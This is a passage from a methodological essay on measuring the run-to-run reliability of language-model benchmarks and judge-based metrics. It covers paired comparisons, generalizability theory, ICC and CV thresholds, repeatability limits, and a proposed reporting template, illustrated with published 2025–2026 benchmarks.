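Wang reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that averaging several answers per question can greatly improve an evaluation. The main difference is that Wang compares pairs of models on the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of the difficulty cancels in the difference. The noise does not cancel, because the two models' random draws are independent. For models A and B, the variance of the difference in scores is

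$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_d^2+\frac{\sigma_{e,A}^2+\sigma_{e,B}^2}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between items of the difference in long-run scores. If both models have the same $\sigma_\mu^2$ and their long-run scores correlate at ρ over the items, then $\sigma_d^2=2\sigma_\mu^2(1-\rho)$.

Averaging repeated runs helps most when comparing models that do poorly on the same questions. Suppose two models each have an item variance of 0.19 and a noise variance of 0.05, close to the values for GPT-4.1. Unlimited repetition narrows the interval for one model's score by 11%. If the two models' long-run scores correlate at 0.9, $\sigma_d^2$ is only 0.038 while the noise adds up to 0.10, so unlimited repetition narrows the interval for their difference by 48%, and five runs narrow it by 35%. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited repetition narrows it by only 19%.

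Wang illustrates the effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

The gain is largest when comparing two versions of one model. Wang followed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as noise did. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from an inconclusive 1.7 standard errors to a clear 3.5.

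Pairing is probably not the whole explanation, because Wang's results were noisier even before pairing. Wang finds that the long-run scores on many benchmarks fit a distribution under which noise makes up half of a single model's total variance, compared with about a quarter for the median model in the LeetCode study. Temperature may account for some of this difference. Wang finds that noise tends to dominate paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the differences between items dominated at 0.2 even after pairing. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3. Nobody has yet varied the temperature on the LeetCode problems to separate the two explanations.

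Pairing doesn't guarantee a clear result either. Zhou and colleagues also used paired comparisons for their ranking, and after five runs they could separate only 3 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models. They could not separate Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Qwen-Plus, for example, even though the two were 5.5 points apart.

Wang also points out that enough averaging makes any consistent difference statistically significant, however small. Suppose model A answers each true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and model B 61%. Enough runs will show that B is better. But if users take the most common of many answers to each question, both models will be right nearly every time, and the difference will have no practical effect.

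### Prompts and judges

So far only the items and the random draws have varied. Generalizability theory, developed in educational testing, extends the same accounting to every condition that could reasonably have been different, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge. Each kind of condition is a facet. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, sets out a design in which every response gets a rating under every combination of prompt and judge model, several times over. The variance of the ratings then splits into these parts:

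- differences between the responses, which are what the ratings should detect;
- differences in severity between prompts and between judges;
- interactions, where one prompt or judge favours certain responses more than another does;
- run noise, which is whatever still varies when the response, prompt and judge all stay the same.

The severity differences and interactions are the same in every run with a given prompt and judge, so repeated runs cannot detect them.

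For benchmarks, the things to compare are usually whole systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a model with systems, items, judges and runs. If every system answers the same N items and the same J judges grade each answer R times, the error variance in comparing systems is

$$\sigma_{rel}^2=\frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{NJ}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NJR}$$

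Here $\sigma_{si}^2$ measures how much particular items suit particular systems, $\sigma_{sj}^2$ how much particular judges favour particular systems, and $\sigma_{sij}^2$ how much a judge's preference among systems changes from item to item. There is no term for a judge's overall severity because it shifts every system's score equally and cancels out when systems are compared.

The generalizability coefficient, G, is the reliability coefficient for this wider set of errors:

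$$G=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{rel}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the systems' true scores. Estimating the variances is a G-study, and using them to compare possible designs is a D-study, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains.

In this invented example, the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation is 20 points for the interaction between system and item, 2 points for the interaction between system and judge, 10 points for the interaction among system, item and judge, and 10 points for the run noise in a single grade.

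| Design | Grades per system | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 judge, 1 run | 500 | 5.20 | 0.63 |
| 500 items, 1 judge, 10 runs | 5,000 | 5.02 | 0.64 |
| 5,000 items, 1 judge, 1 run | 5,000 | 4.12 | 0.69 |
| 500 items, 4 judges, 1 run | 2,000 | 1.90 | 0.83 |

With 500 items and one judge, regrading the same answers would give a run-to-run standard deviation of only 0.45 points, or a CV of 0.6% for a system that scores 70. But the judge's preferences for particular systems have a standard deviation of 2 points, which ten runs or ten times as many items would not reduce. Adding three judges would halve it for less money if the judges' preferences are independent, but would help less if they share preferences.

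Whether a judge's preferences count as error depends on what the score is claimed to measure, as it did for the items. If a benchmark specifies one judge for everyone to use, that judge's preferences are part of what the score means. If the score is meant to measure quality in general, another good judge would have worked just as well, and the differences between their preferences show how uncertain the result is.

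The best use of a budget depends on which source of variance is largest. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used a D-study to divide model calls among items, prompts and repeats for the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimate, so the plan added items until none were left, then added prompts. A plan that added only items stopped improving once it had used them all. Combining items and prompts roughly halved the error.

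With one run, run noise cannot be separated from the most detailed interaction, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three. With two judges, the estimated variance between judges is about as uncertain as a standard deviation computed from two runs. The estimate of $\sigma_s^2$ is similarly uncertain when there are only a few systems, so reports should give the error in points alongside G.

### A pipeline whose steps differ in reliability

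Many metrics involve more than one model call, and each step can affect reliability differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on automated interpretability, which tries to describe what happens inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which should respond to one kind of text. One language model (the explainer) reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A second (the scorer) uses the description to predict how the feature behaves on other texts.

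The researchers used four metrics. Simulation measures the correlation between the predicted and actual strength of the feature's response. Detection tests whether the scorer can pick out the texts that activate the feature. Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can tell if the right words in those texts are marked. Purity measures whether the texts with the strongest responses are the ones that fit the description.

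They varied one step at a time for about 100 to 270 features in each of two models, the small Pythia-160M (2023) and Apertus-8B (2025), always with Gemini Flash as the scorer. The table gives the ICC of a feature's score when each step changes, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts (4) | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
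| Random choice of example texts (5) | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description (original and 3 paraphrases) | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation looks either highly reliable or useless, depending on what is varied. Paraphrasing a description barely changed the scores, but writing a new description from ten other example texts in the feature's top 100 left no detectable consistency. The scorer's randomness can't explain this, because the paraphrase test includes it too, and on Apertus everything that varied in that test made up only about 7% of the variance. Only rescoring the same descriptions would probably have given a reliability above 0.9.

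On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections of texts, even though the scores of single features changed a great deal. Some of that change may be real, since a feature that responds to program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less plausible.

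The study concludes from fuzzing's low reliability under paraphrasing that the metric responds to wording instead of meaning. But the scorer could also be noisy on that task. The study includes no repeated runs with nothing changed, and a few of these would have been enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Their main claim is that pipeline choices cause more variance than the type of autoencoder, which is what researchers usually want to compare. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. These shares are approximate because they rest on only three types of autoencoder and two explainers, and because the statistical model, as printed, has no term for leftover noise, so any noise is counted under the named sources. A direct comparison still supports the claim, since the differences between the types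 were mostly small and changed direction from one metric to another. The result matters most for comparisons between papers that used different pipelines.

### Judges that agree on order but not on level

In *QuAD*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the judge and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. QuAD helps researchers decide whether a set of free-text survey answers is worth analysing by group, such as students' year of study. A judge model rates how different the answers are from one another, and the program turns these ratings into four summary metrics. One of them, the general match ratio, measures how well clusters of similar answers match the groups. Another, the data distinguishability ratio, is higher when answers from different groups differ more than answers from the same group.

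Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure three times with each of two judges from 2024–25, using the same artificial survey answers and instructions.

| | Qwen-Max | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of distances between runs | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| General match ratio | 0.839 ± 0.050 | 0.956 ± 0.008 |
| Data distinguishability ratio | 0.231 ± 0.026 | 0.321 ± 0.018 |

The two judges' distances correlated at 0.87. The attenuation formula gives the same expected value, √(0.80 × 0.94) = 0.87, for two judges that differ only by run noise. This suggests that, apart from noise, the judges ordered the distances almost identically, although the formula is exact only for Pearson correlations and the comparison assumes that the observed 0.87 came from single runs.

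Their summary scores still differed. DeepSeek's distinguishability ratio was 39% higher than Qwen's, a gap of about five standard errors. The gap in the match ratio is less certain because three runs per judge give a poor estimate of the noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the metrics are repeatable within a model but that their absolute values are not interchangeable between models. If a researcher assessed one survey with Qwen and another with DeepSeek, the second could appear to separate its groups better even if both surveys contained the same answers.

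## What can a stability threshold establish?

Stability checks often conclude that a metric is stable because its CV was below 5% or its ICC was above 0.75. These cut-offs are conventions, and the same number can be labelled differently under different conventions. Three runs are also often too few to show that a metric meets the cut-off. It is more useful to start from the decision that depends on the score and work out how much noise that decision can tolerate.

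### Where the cut-offs come from

The labels for the ICC come from research on people. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, a guide for medical researchers, sets out the two usual scales, one by Cicchetti and Sparrow and one by Koo and Li.

| ICC | Cicchetti and Sparrow | Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | Fair | Poor |
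| 0.50 to 0.60 | Fair | Moderate |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Good | Moderate |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | Excellent | Good |
| Above 0.90 | Excellent | Excellent |

Cicchetti's scale and Koo and Li's scale give an ICC the same label only when it is very low or very high. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.67 among three judge models and calls it good, following Cicchetti. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) applies Koo and Li's scale, on which 0.67 would be moderate, to its three repeated runs.

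Researchers sometimes confuse the scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* attributes Cicchetti's bands to Koo and Li. It then describes its own ICC of 0.751 as good, although that value is excellent under those bands.

According to the orthopaedics guide, no ICC value is a standard acceptable level, and Koo and Li's labels should be applied only with at least 30 varied items and three raters. The guide also says the label should depend on the 95% interval, not on the estimate alone. Few checks of language-model metrics would meet these conditions. Del Campo and colleagues tested a judge of asteroid-mission plans on 20 plans and found an ICC of 0.748, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.87. That interval runs from moderate to good on Koo and Li's scale and from fair to excellent on the other.

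The usual thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha are 0.67 for acceptable reliability and 0.80 for good reliability. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) cite both in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration. They applied one factual-correctness metric to two tasks and measured how well three judge models agreed. Alpha was 0.68 for question answering and 0.55 for summaries, so whether the metric meets the lower threshold depends on the texts.

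The 5% and 10% limits for the CV have even less justification. They are round numbers, and since the CV depends on where a scale puts its zero, the same amount of noise can fall on either side of them. *GameWorld* (2026), which tests models on 34 video games, ran its full benchmark ten times for each of four setups. Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) had a success rate of 12.7 ± 1.2% with one interface and 12.5 ± 1.3% with another. The CVs are 9.4% and 10.4%, so only the first setup would pass a 10% limit. On the benchmark's other score, average progress through the games, both setups had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but the mean was near 31, so the CV was only 3.6%.

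Different measures can also disagree about the same runs. *Video-Bench* (2025) had a judge rate the image quality of generated videos three times with identical settings. Alpha was 0.867, comfortably above 0.80, but only 67% of the videos got the same rating every time. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three open models from 2024–25 marked 291 exam criteria five times each. These were the results:

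| Model | ICC | Same mark in all five runs | Average standard deviation per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.874 | 49.8% | 0.25 marks |
| Pixtral | 0.862 | 36.4% | 0.30 marks |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.790 | 41.9% | 0.32 marks |

All three models have an ICC above the 0.75 threshold. Yet more than half of the criteria got different marks in different runs, which may matter to a student near the pass mark. Pixtral also has a higher ICC than Qwen but lower exact agreement. The paper marks the 0.75 threshold in a figure but warns that it is not a criterion for deployment. I think this warning should extend to any single threshold, because the acceptable error depends on what the marks are used to decide.

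### What a handful of runs can show

An observed CV below the limit does not establish that the true CV is below it. The one-sided 95% upper bound comes from the same chi-squared distribution as the interval for the run-to-run standard deviation. Writing $q_{0.05}$ for the point that cuts off the lowest 5% of the distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom,

$$\text{CV}_{\text{upper}} = \text{CV}_{\text{observed}}\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{q_{0.05}}}$$

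This ignores the uncertainty in the mean, which has little effect when the CV is a few per cent. For three runs, $q_{0.05}$ is 0.103 and the factor is 4.4.

| Runs (R) | Upper bound if the observed CV is 2% | Highest observed CV that establishes "below 5%" | Chance that a metric with a true CV of 8% shows less than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 1.1% | 32% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 18% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 6% |
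| 20 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 1% |

An observed CV of 2% over three runs is not enough to establish that the true CV is below 5%, but over five runs it is just enough. Item scores give a much tighter upper bound if the noise is independent between items. For example, if two runs over 100 equally noisy items give an observed CV of 2%, the upper bound on the true CV is about 2.3%.

*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, meets the stricter standard. It ran GLM-5.1 (2026) five times and got a mean score of 67.28 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so the CV is 1.4%, with an upper bound of 3.3%. But that bound applies only to the overall score. On 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and user persona, the agent passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others. *AgentLens* uses these inconsistent results to find the scenarios where the agent is fragile, which is arguably more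 useful than the CV.

Even a properly computed bound covers only the conditions under which the runs took place. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's default score and that of an "oracle" version. For DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026), three reruns gave gaps of 62.7, 62.9 and 63.8 points. Their CV is 1.0%, with an upper bound of 4.3%, so the gap passes a 5% limit even with three runs. Based on these reruns, a further run should fall within about 3 points of their mean, but the original experiment gave 69.3, which is 6 points away. This is the most extreme of ten such comparisons in the paper, so it could be chance, but something may also have changed between the original experiment and the reruns.

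A limit on how far the correlation with human labels moves between runs is flawed in a different way, because it is easier to pass with fewer runs. The range, the highest value minus the lowest, grows as runs are added. For normally distributed values, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten. Suppose a metric's correlation varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the range must stay below 0.05. The metric passes 82% of the time with three runs, 61% with five and 24% with ten, which gives authors an incentive to do fewer runs. Reporting the standard deviation of the correlations removes this incentive, although three runs are still too few to estimate it well.

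Reporting that the ranking was the same in every run has the same flaw. Two equally good systems have a 25% chance of keeping the same order across three runs, but only a 0.2% chance across ten. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran three rounds. Hy4-Preview came first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second every time, with averages of 35.8 and 29.7. Their standard deviations were 3.9 and 2.1, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors. With so few runs, it would have to be about 2.8 to be significant at the 5% level. The unchanged order therefore doesn't establish that Hy4-Preview is better, though the task-level scores might.

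### A threshold set by the decision

Suppose the decision is which of two models to use, and each has had one run. Both scores contain noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{run}$, so their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{run}$. If the models are equally good on these items, the difference will exceed

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{run} \approx 2.77\,\sigma_{run}$$

only 5% of the time. Metrologists call this the repeatability limit. A smaller difference could easily come from repetition noise alone. If each score is the average of R runs, the limit falls to $2.77\,\sigma_{run}/\sqrt{R}$.

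For example, two models score 0.62 and 0.64 on a metric with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.01. The CV is about 1.6%, which is within any of the usual limits. But the repeatability limit is 0.028 and the scores differ by only 0.02, so a single run of each model is not enough to distinguish them. Averaging five runs per model lowers the limit to 0.012, which is smaller than the difference. This result applies only to the items tested, because the run-to-run standard deviation doesn't include noise from the choice of items.

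The calculation assumes $\sigma_{run}$ is known. If an evaluator has only an estimate s from a few earlier runs, the multiplier for two new single runs rises from 2.77 to 3.2 with ten earlier runs, 3.9 with five and 6.1 with three. In the example, if s were 0.01 from three earlier runs, the gap would have to be 0.061.

Two published checks show how misleading a CV limit can be here. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, had its judge score fixed outputs from GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 (both 2026) three times. The success rates averaged 42.5% and 41.3%, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, so both CVs are close to 2%. The paper concludes that the noise is small and does not change the ranking. But to be distinguished from noise, single runs would have to differ by more than the repeatability limit of 2.4 points, and three-run averages by about 2.0. The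 averages differ by only 1.3. Kimi's best run (41.9%) also beat GPT-5.4's worst (41.5%), so scoring each model only once could have reversed the ranking.

In *GameWorld*, by contrast, the success rates had CVs of up to 10%. With one interface, the larger Qwen model scored 13.8 ± 0.7% and the smaller one 12.7 ± 1.2%. Single runs would have to differ by about 2.7 points to separate the models, but each score is an average of ten runs, so the gap of 1.1 points is 2.5 standard errors. Ten runs of this noisier metric could separate two models that were closer together than the two that three runs of the steadier metric could not. With the other interface, the same gap was only 1.8 standard errors, so the evidence that the larger model is better is not overwhelming. *GameWorld* warns against reading much into small differences without reruns.

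To set a threshold, an evaluator can start with δ, the smallest difference that would change the decision. Single runs are enough if $\sigma_{run}$ is below δ/2.77. Otherwise the number of runs per model has to be at least

$$R = \left(\frac{2.77\,\sigma_{run}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

At this R, a true difference of exactly δ reaches the limit only half the time. Replacing 2.77 with 3.96 raises the chance to 80%. In the example above, where δ = 0.02 and $\sigma_{run}$ = 0.01, this requires four runs of each model instead of two.

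Other decisions need different limits. When a model is compared with a fixed pass mark, only one score is noisy, so that score has to exceed the mark by 1.64 $\sigma_{run}$ for the evaluator to be 95% confident that the model passes. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a single run at 0.62 is enough for a pass mark of 0.60. If choosing the slightly worse of two models would do little harm, 95% confidence may be unnecessary. With the same standard deviation and true scores of 0.62 and 0.64, one run of each model ranks the better one first 92% of the time.

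A leaderboard needs a higher limit, because 2.77 applies to one pair chosen in advance. If ten equally good systems have one run each, the best and worst scores will differ by 3.1 standard deviations on average. The limit has to be about 4.5 standard deviations for a 95% chance that no pair among the ten exceeds it.

### What four benchmarks infer from their checks

*MiroEval* reran its GPT judges to give each of four research agents three scores on 30 tasks. The ranking was the same every time. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points, but recalculating them from the printed scores with the usual divisor of R − 1 gives 0.4 to 0.9. The pooled standard deviation for the four agents is 0.63, which gives a repeatability limit of about 1.7 points, or 2.1 after allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. The averages of neighbouring agents are 2.1 to 2.3 points apart, so the three-run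 averages separate the four agents if judge noise is the only source of variation considered.

The conclusion does not extend to the rest of the table. MiniMax and ChatGLM, which were not among the four, are 0.3 points apart on the same tasks. If the judge is equally noisy for them, it would take about 34 runs of each for a gap that small to exceed the limit. Another robustness check in *MiroEval* also leaves a close ranking uncertain. Replacing the GPT judges with Gemini models raised six systems' scores by 13 to 17 points and left their order unchanged. But OpenAI's agent led MiroThinker-1.7 by only 0.1 points (89.9 against 89.8), down from 1.2 with the GPT judges, so another run could easily have reversed them.

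In *GameCraft-Bench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that build complete video games. For tasks from two of the 15 game families, they had GPT-5.5 (2026) score the same recorded gameplay ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviations for two agents were between 0.0036 and 0.0050. They reasonably conclude that the rankings are robust to noise from repeated judging. The two families contain only 11 of the 140 tasks, so noise in the full benchmark would be even smaller if the other families behave similarly.

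The check does not cover variation in how the games are built, because each agent built each game only once. Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) leads GPT-5.5 by 1.97 points out of 100. Over 140 tasks, that lead would fall within the repeatability limit if an agent's score on one task typically varied by more than 8.4 points from one attempt to the next. Nobody has measured this variation for *GameCraft-Bench*, but in *Accelerate Bench*, where the agents also write code, an agent's score on one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. The lead may well be real, but ten judge runs on the same games cannot establish that.

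Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, repeated both stages separately. Their benchmark gives an agent tasks in which two values conflict, and a judge scores how strongly the agent acted on each value, from 0 to 10. They repeated the rollouts (complete attempts at a task) on a subset of tasks, and they also had the judge score fixed rollouts five times:

| What they repeated | Average standard deviation | Share of comparisons between two values with the same winner |
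|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 0.31 | 90.6% |
| Judge calls only | 0.11 to 0.12 | 96.4% |

The ICC across the five judge calls was 0.97, which is excellent on either scale, but most of the noise came from the agents. The judge's share of the noise may be even smaller than it appears in the table, because the table's figures are for single tasks, while 0.31 seems to be for averages over several tasks.

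Dong and colleagues conclude that the general patterns do not depend on a single rollout or judge call. The results support this for the larger effects, since steering an agent towards a value had an effect in the same direction in 92.3% of comparisons. They do not support fine rankings of models. With a standard deviation of 0.31, two models would have to differ by about 0.86 on a value to be reliably distinguished, but the paper's tables mark first and second places that are 0.1 apart, such as GLM 5.1 (7.2) and GPT-5.4 (7.1) on being responsible. The required difference could be smaller for the full set of tasks, but it is hard to say by how much because the stability appendix does not give the number of repeated rollouts.

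Dalerci and colleagues limit their claims the most. They had GPT-4o mini (2024) grade 200 examples per task ten times, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 95% intervals for the four judge-based metrics were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Depending on the task, the gap between the best and worst of the 39 models was 0.21 to 0.34, and the average gap between neighbours in the ranking was 0.006 to 0.009. The intervals are narrow compared with the first gap but about as wide as the second, so Dalerci and colleagues advise reading the ranking as broad tiers. When they also accounted for uncertainty from the choice of examples, they could not distinguish the best model in question answering from 15 others.

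They also found that scores from different judges varied two to four times as much as scores from one judge, so even the tiers could change with another judge. The ten runs were useful because the authors compared the noise with the gaps between models. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing models, made three runs and called the variation acceptable without making this comparison. The comparison would have been favourable, because the closest two of its six models were 2.6 points apart, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3.

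### A reporting template

Some recent papers already report parts of what a reader needs. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) gives the formula for its standard deviation and states that it is neither a standard error nor a confidence interval. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) separates the variation between runs from the variation within tasks, specifies the form of its ICC, and gives one interval for its fixed set of tasks and a wider one that accounts for the choice of tasks. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* repeats Koo and Li's list of what to report for an ICC: the value, the statistical model, whether it describes one score or an average, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and the confidence interval.

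A short report on a sampling-based metric could contain:

1. The decision the score is for, and the smallest difference that would change it.
2. What each run repeated (generation, judging or both) and what stayed fixed, with the judge's version, the settings and the dates.
3. N, K and R, and the score from every run.
4. The run-to-run standard deviation in the scale's own units, with the divisor R − 1 and an upper bound.
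5. The difference that two scores must exceed, for the number of runs behind the published scores.
6. If anyone will use single item scores, their reliability and their noise in scale units.
7. The correlation with human labels, with an interval over items, for the same number of runs.

The check also has to measure how much the statistic that the paper publishes varies. *Accelerate Bench* gives standard deviations for the score of one round, but its main table uses each task's median run. GLM-5.3-Flash is ahead of Grok 4.6 when scored by median runs (27.3 against 26.2), but behind when scored by the average of the three rounds (25.6 against 26.2). Hy3's published score of 9.8 is lower than its score in any of the three rounds.

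For the two models that scored 0.62 and 0.64, with invented details, the main part of the report might read:

> We want to know whether model A is at least 0.02 better than model B. Each score is the average of five runs on the same 300 items. We generated new answers for every run and graded each once, with the same judge and prompt, between 3 and 7 November. A scored 0.64 and B scored 0.62. The run-to-run standard deviation, pooled over both models, was 0.010 (8 degrees of freedom, 95% upper bound 0.017). Two five-run averages must differ by 0.015 to exceed run-to-run noise, so A did better on these items. For new items of the same kind, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.02 to 0.06.
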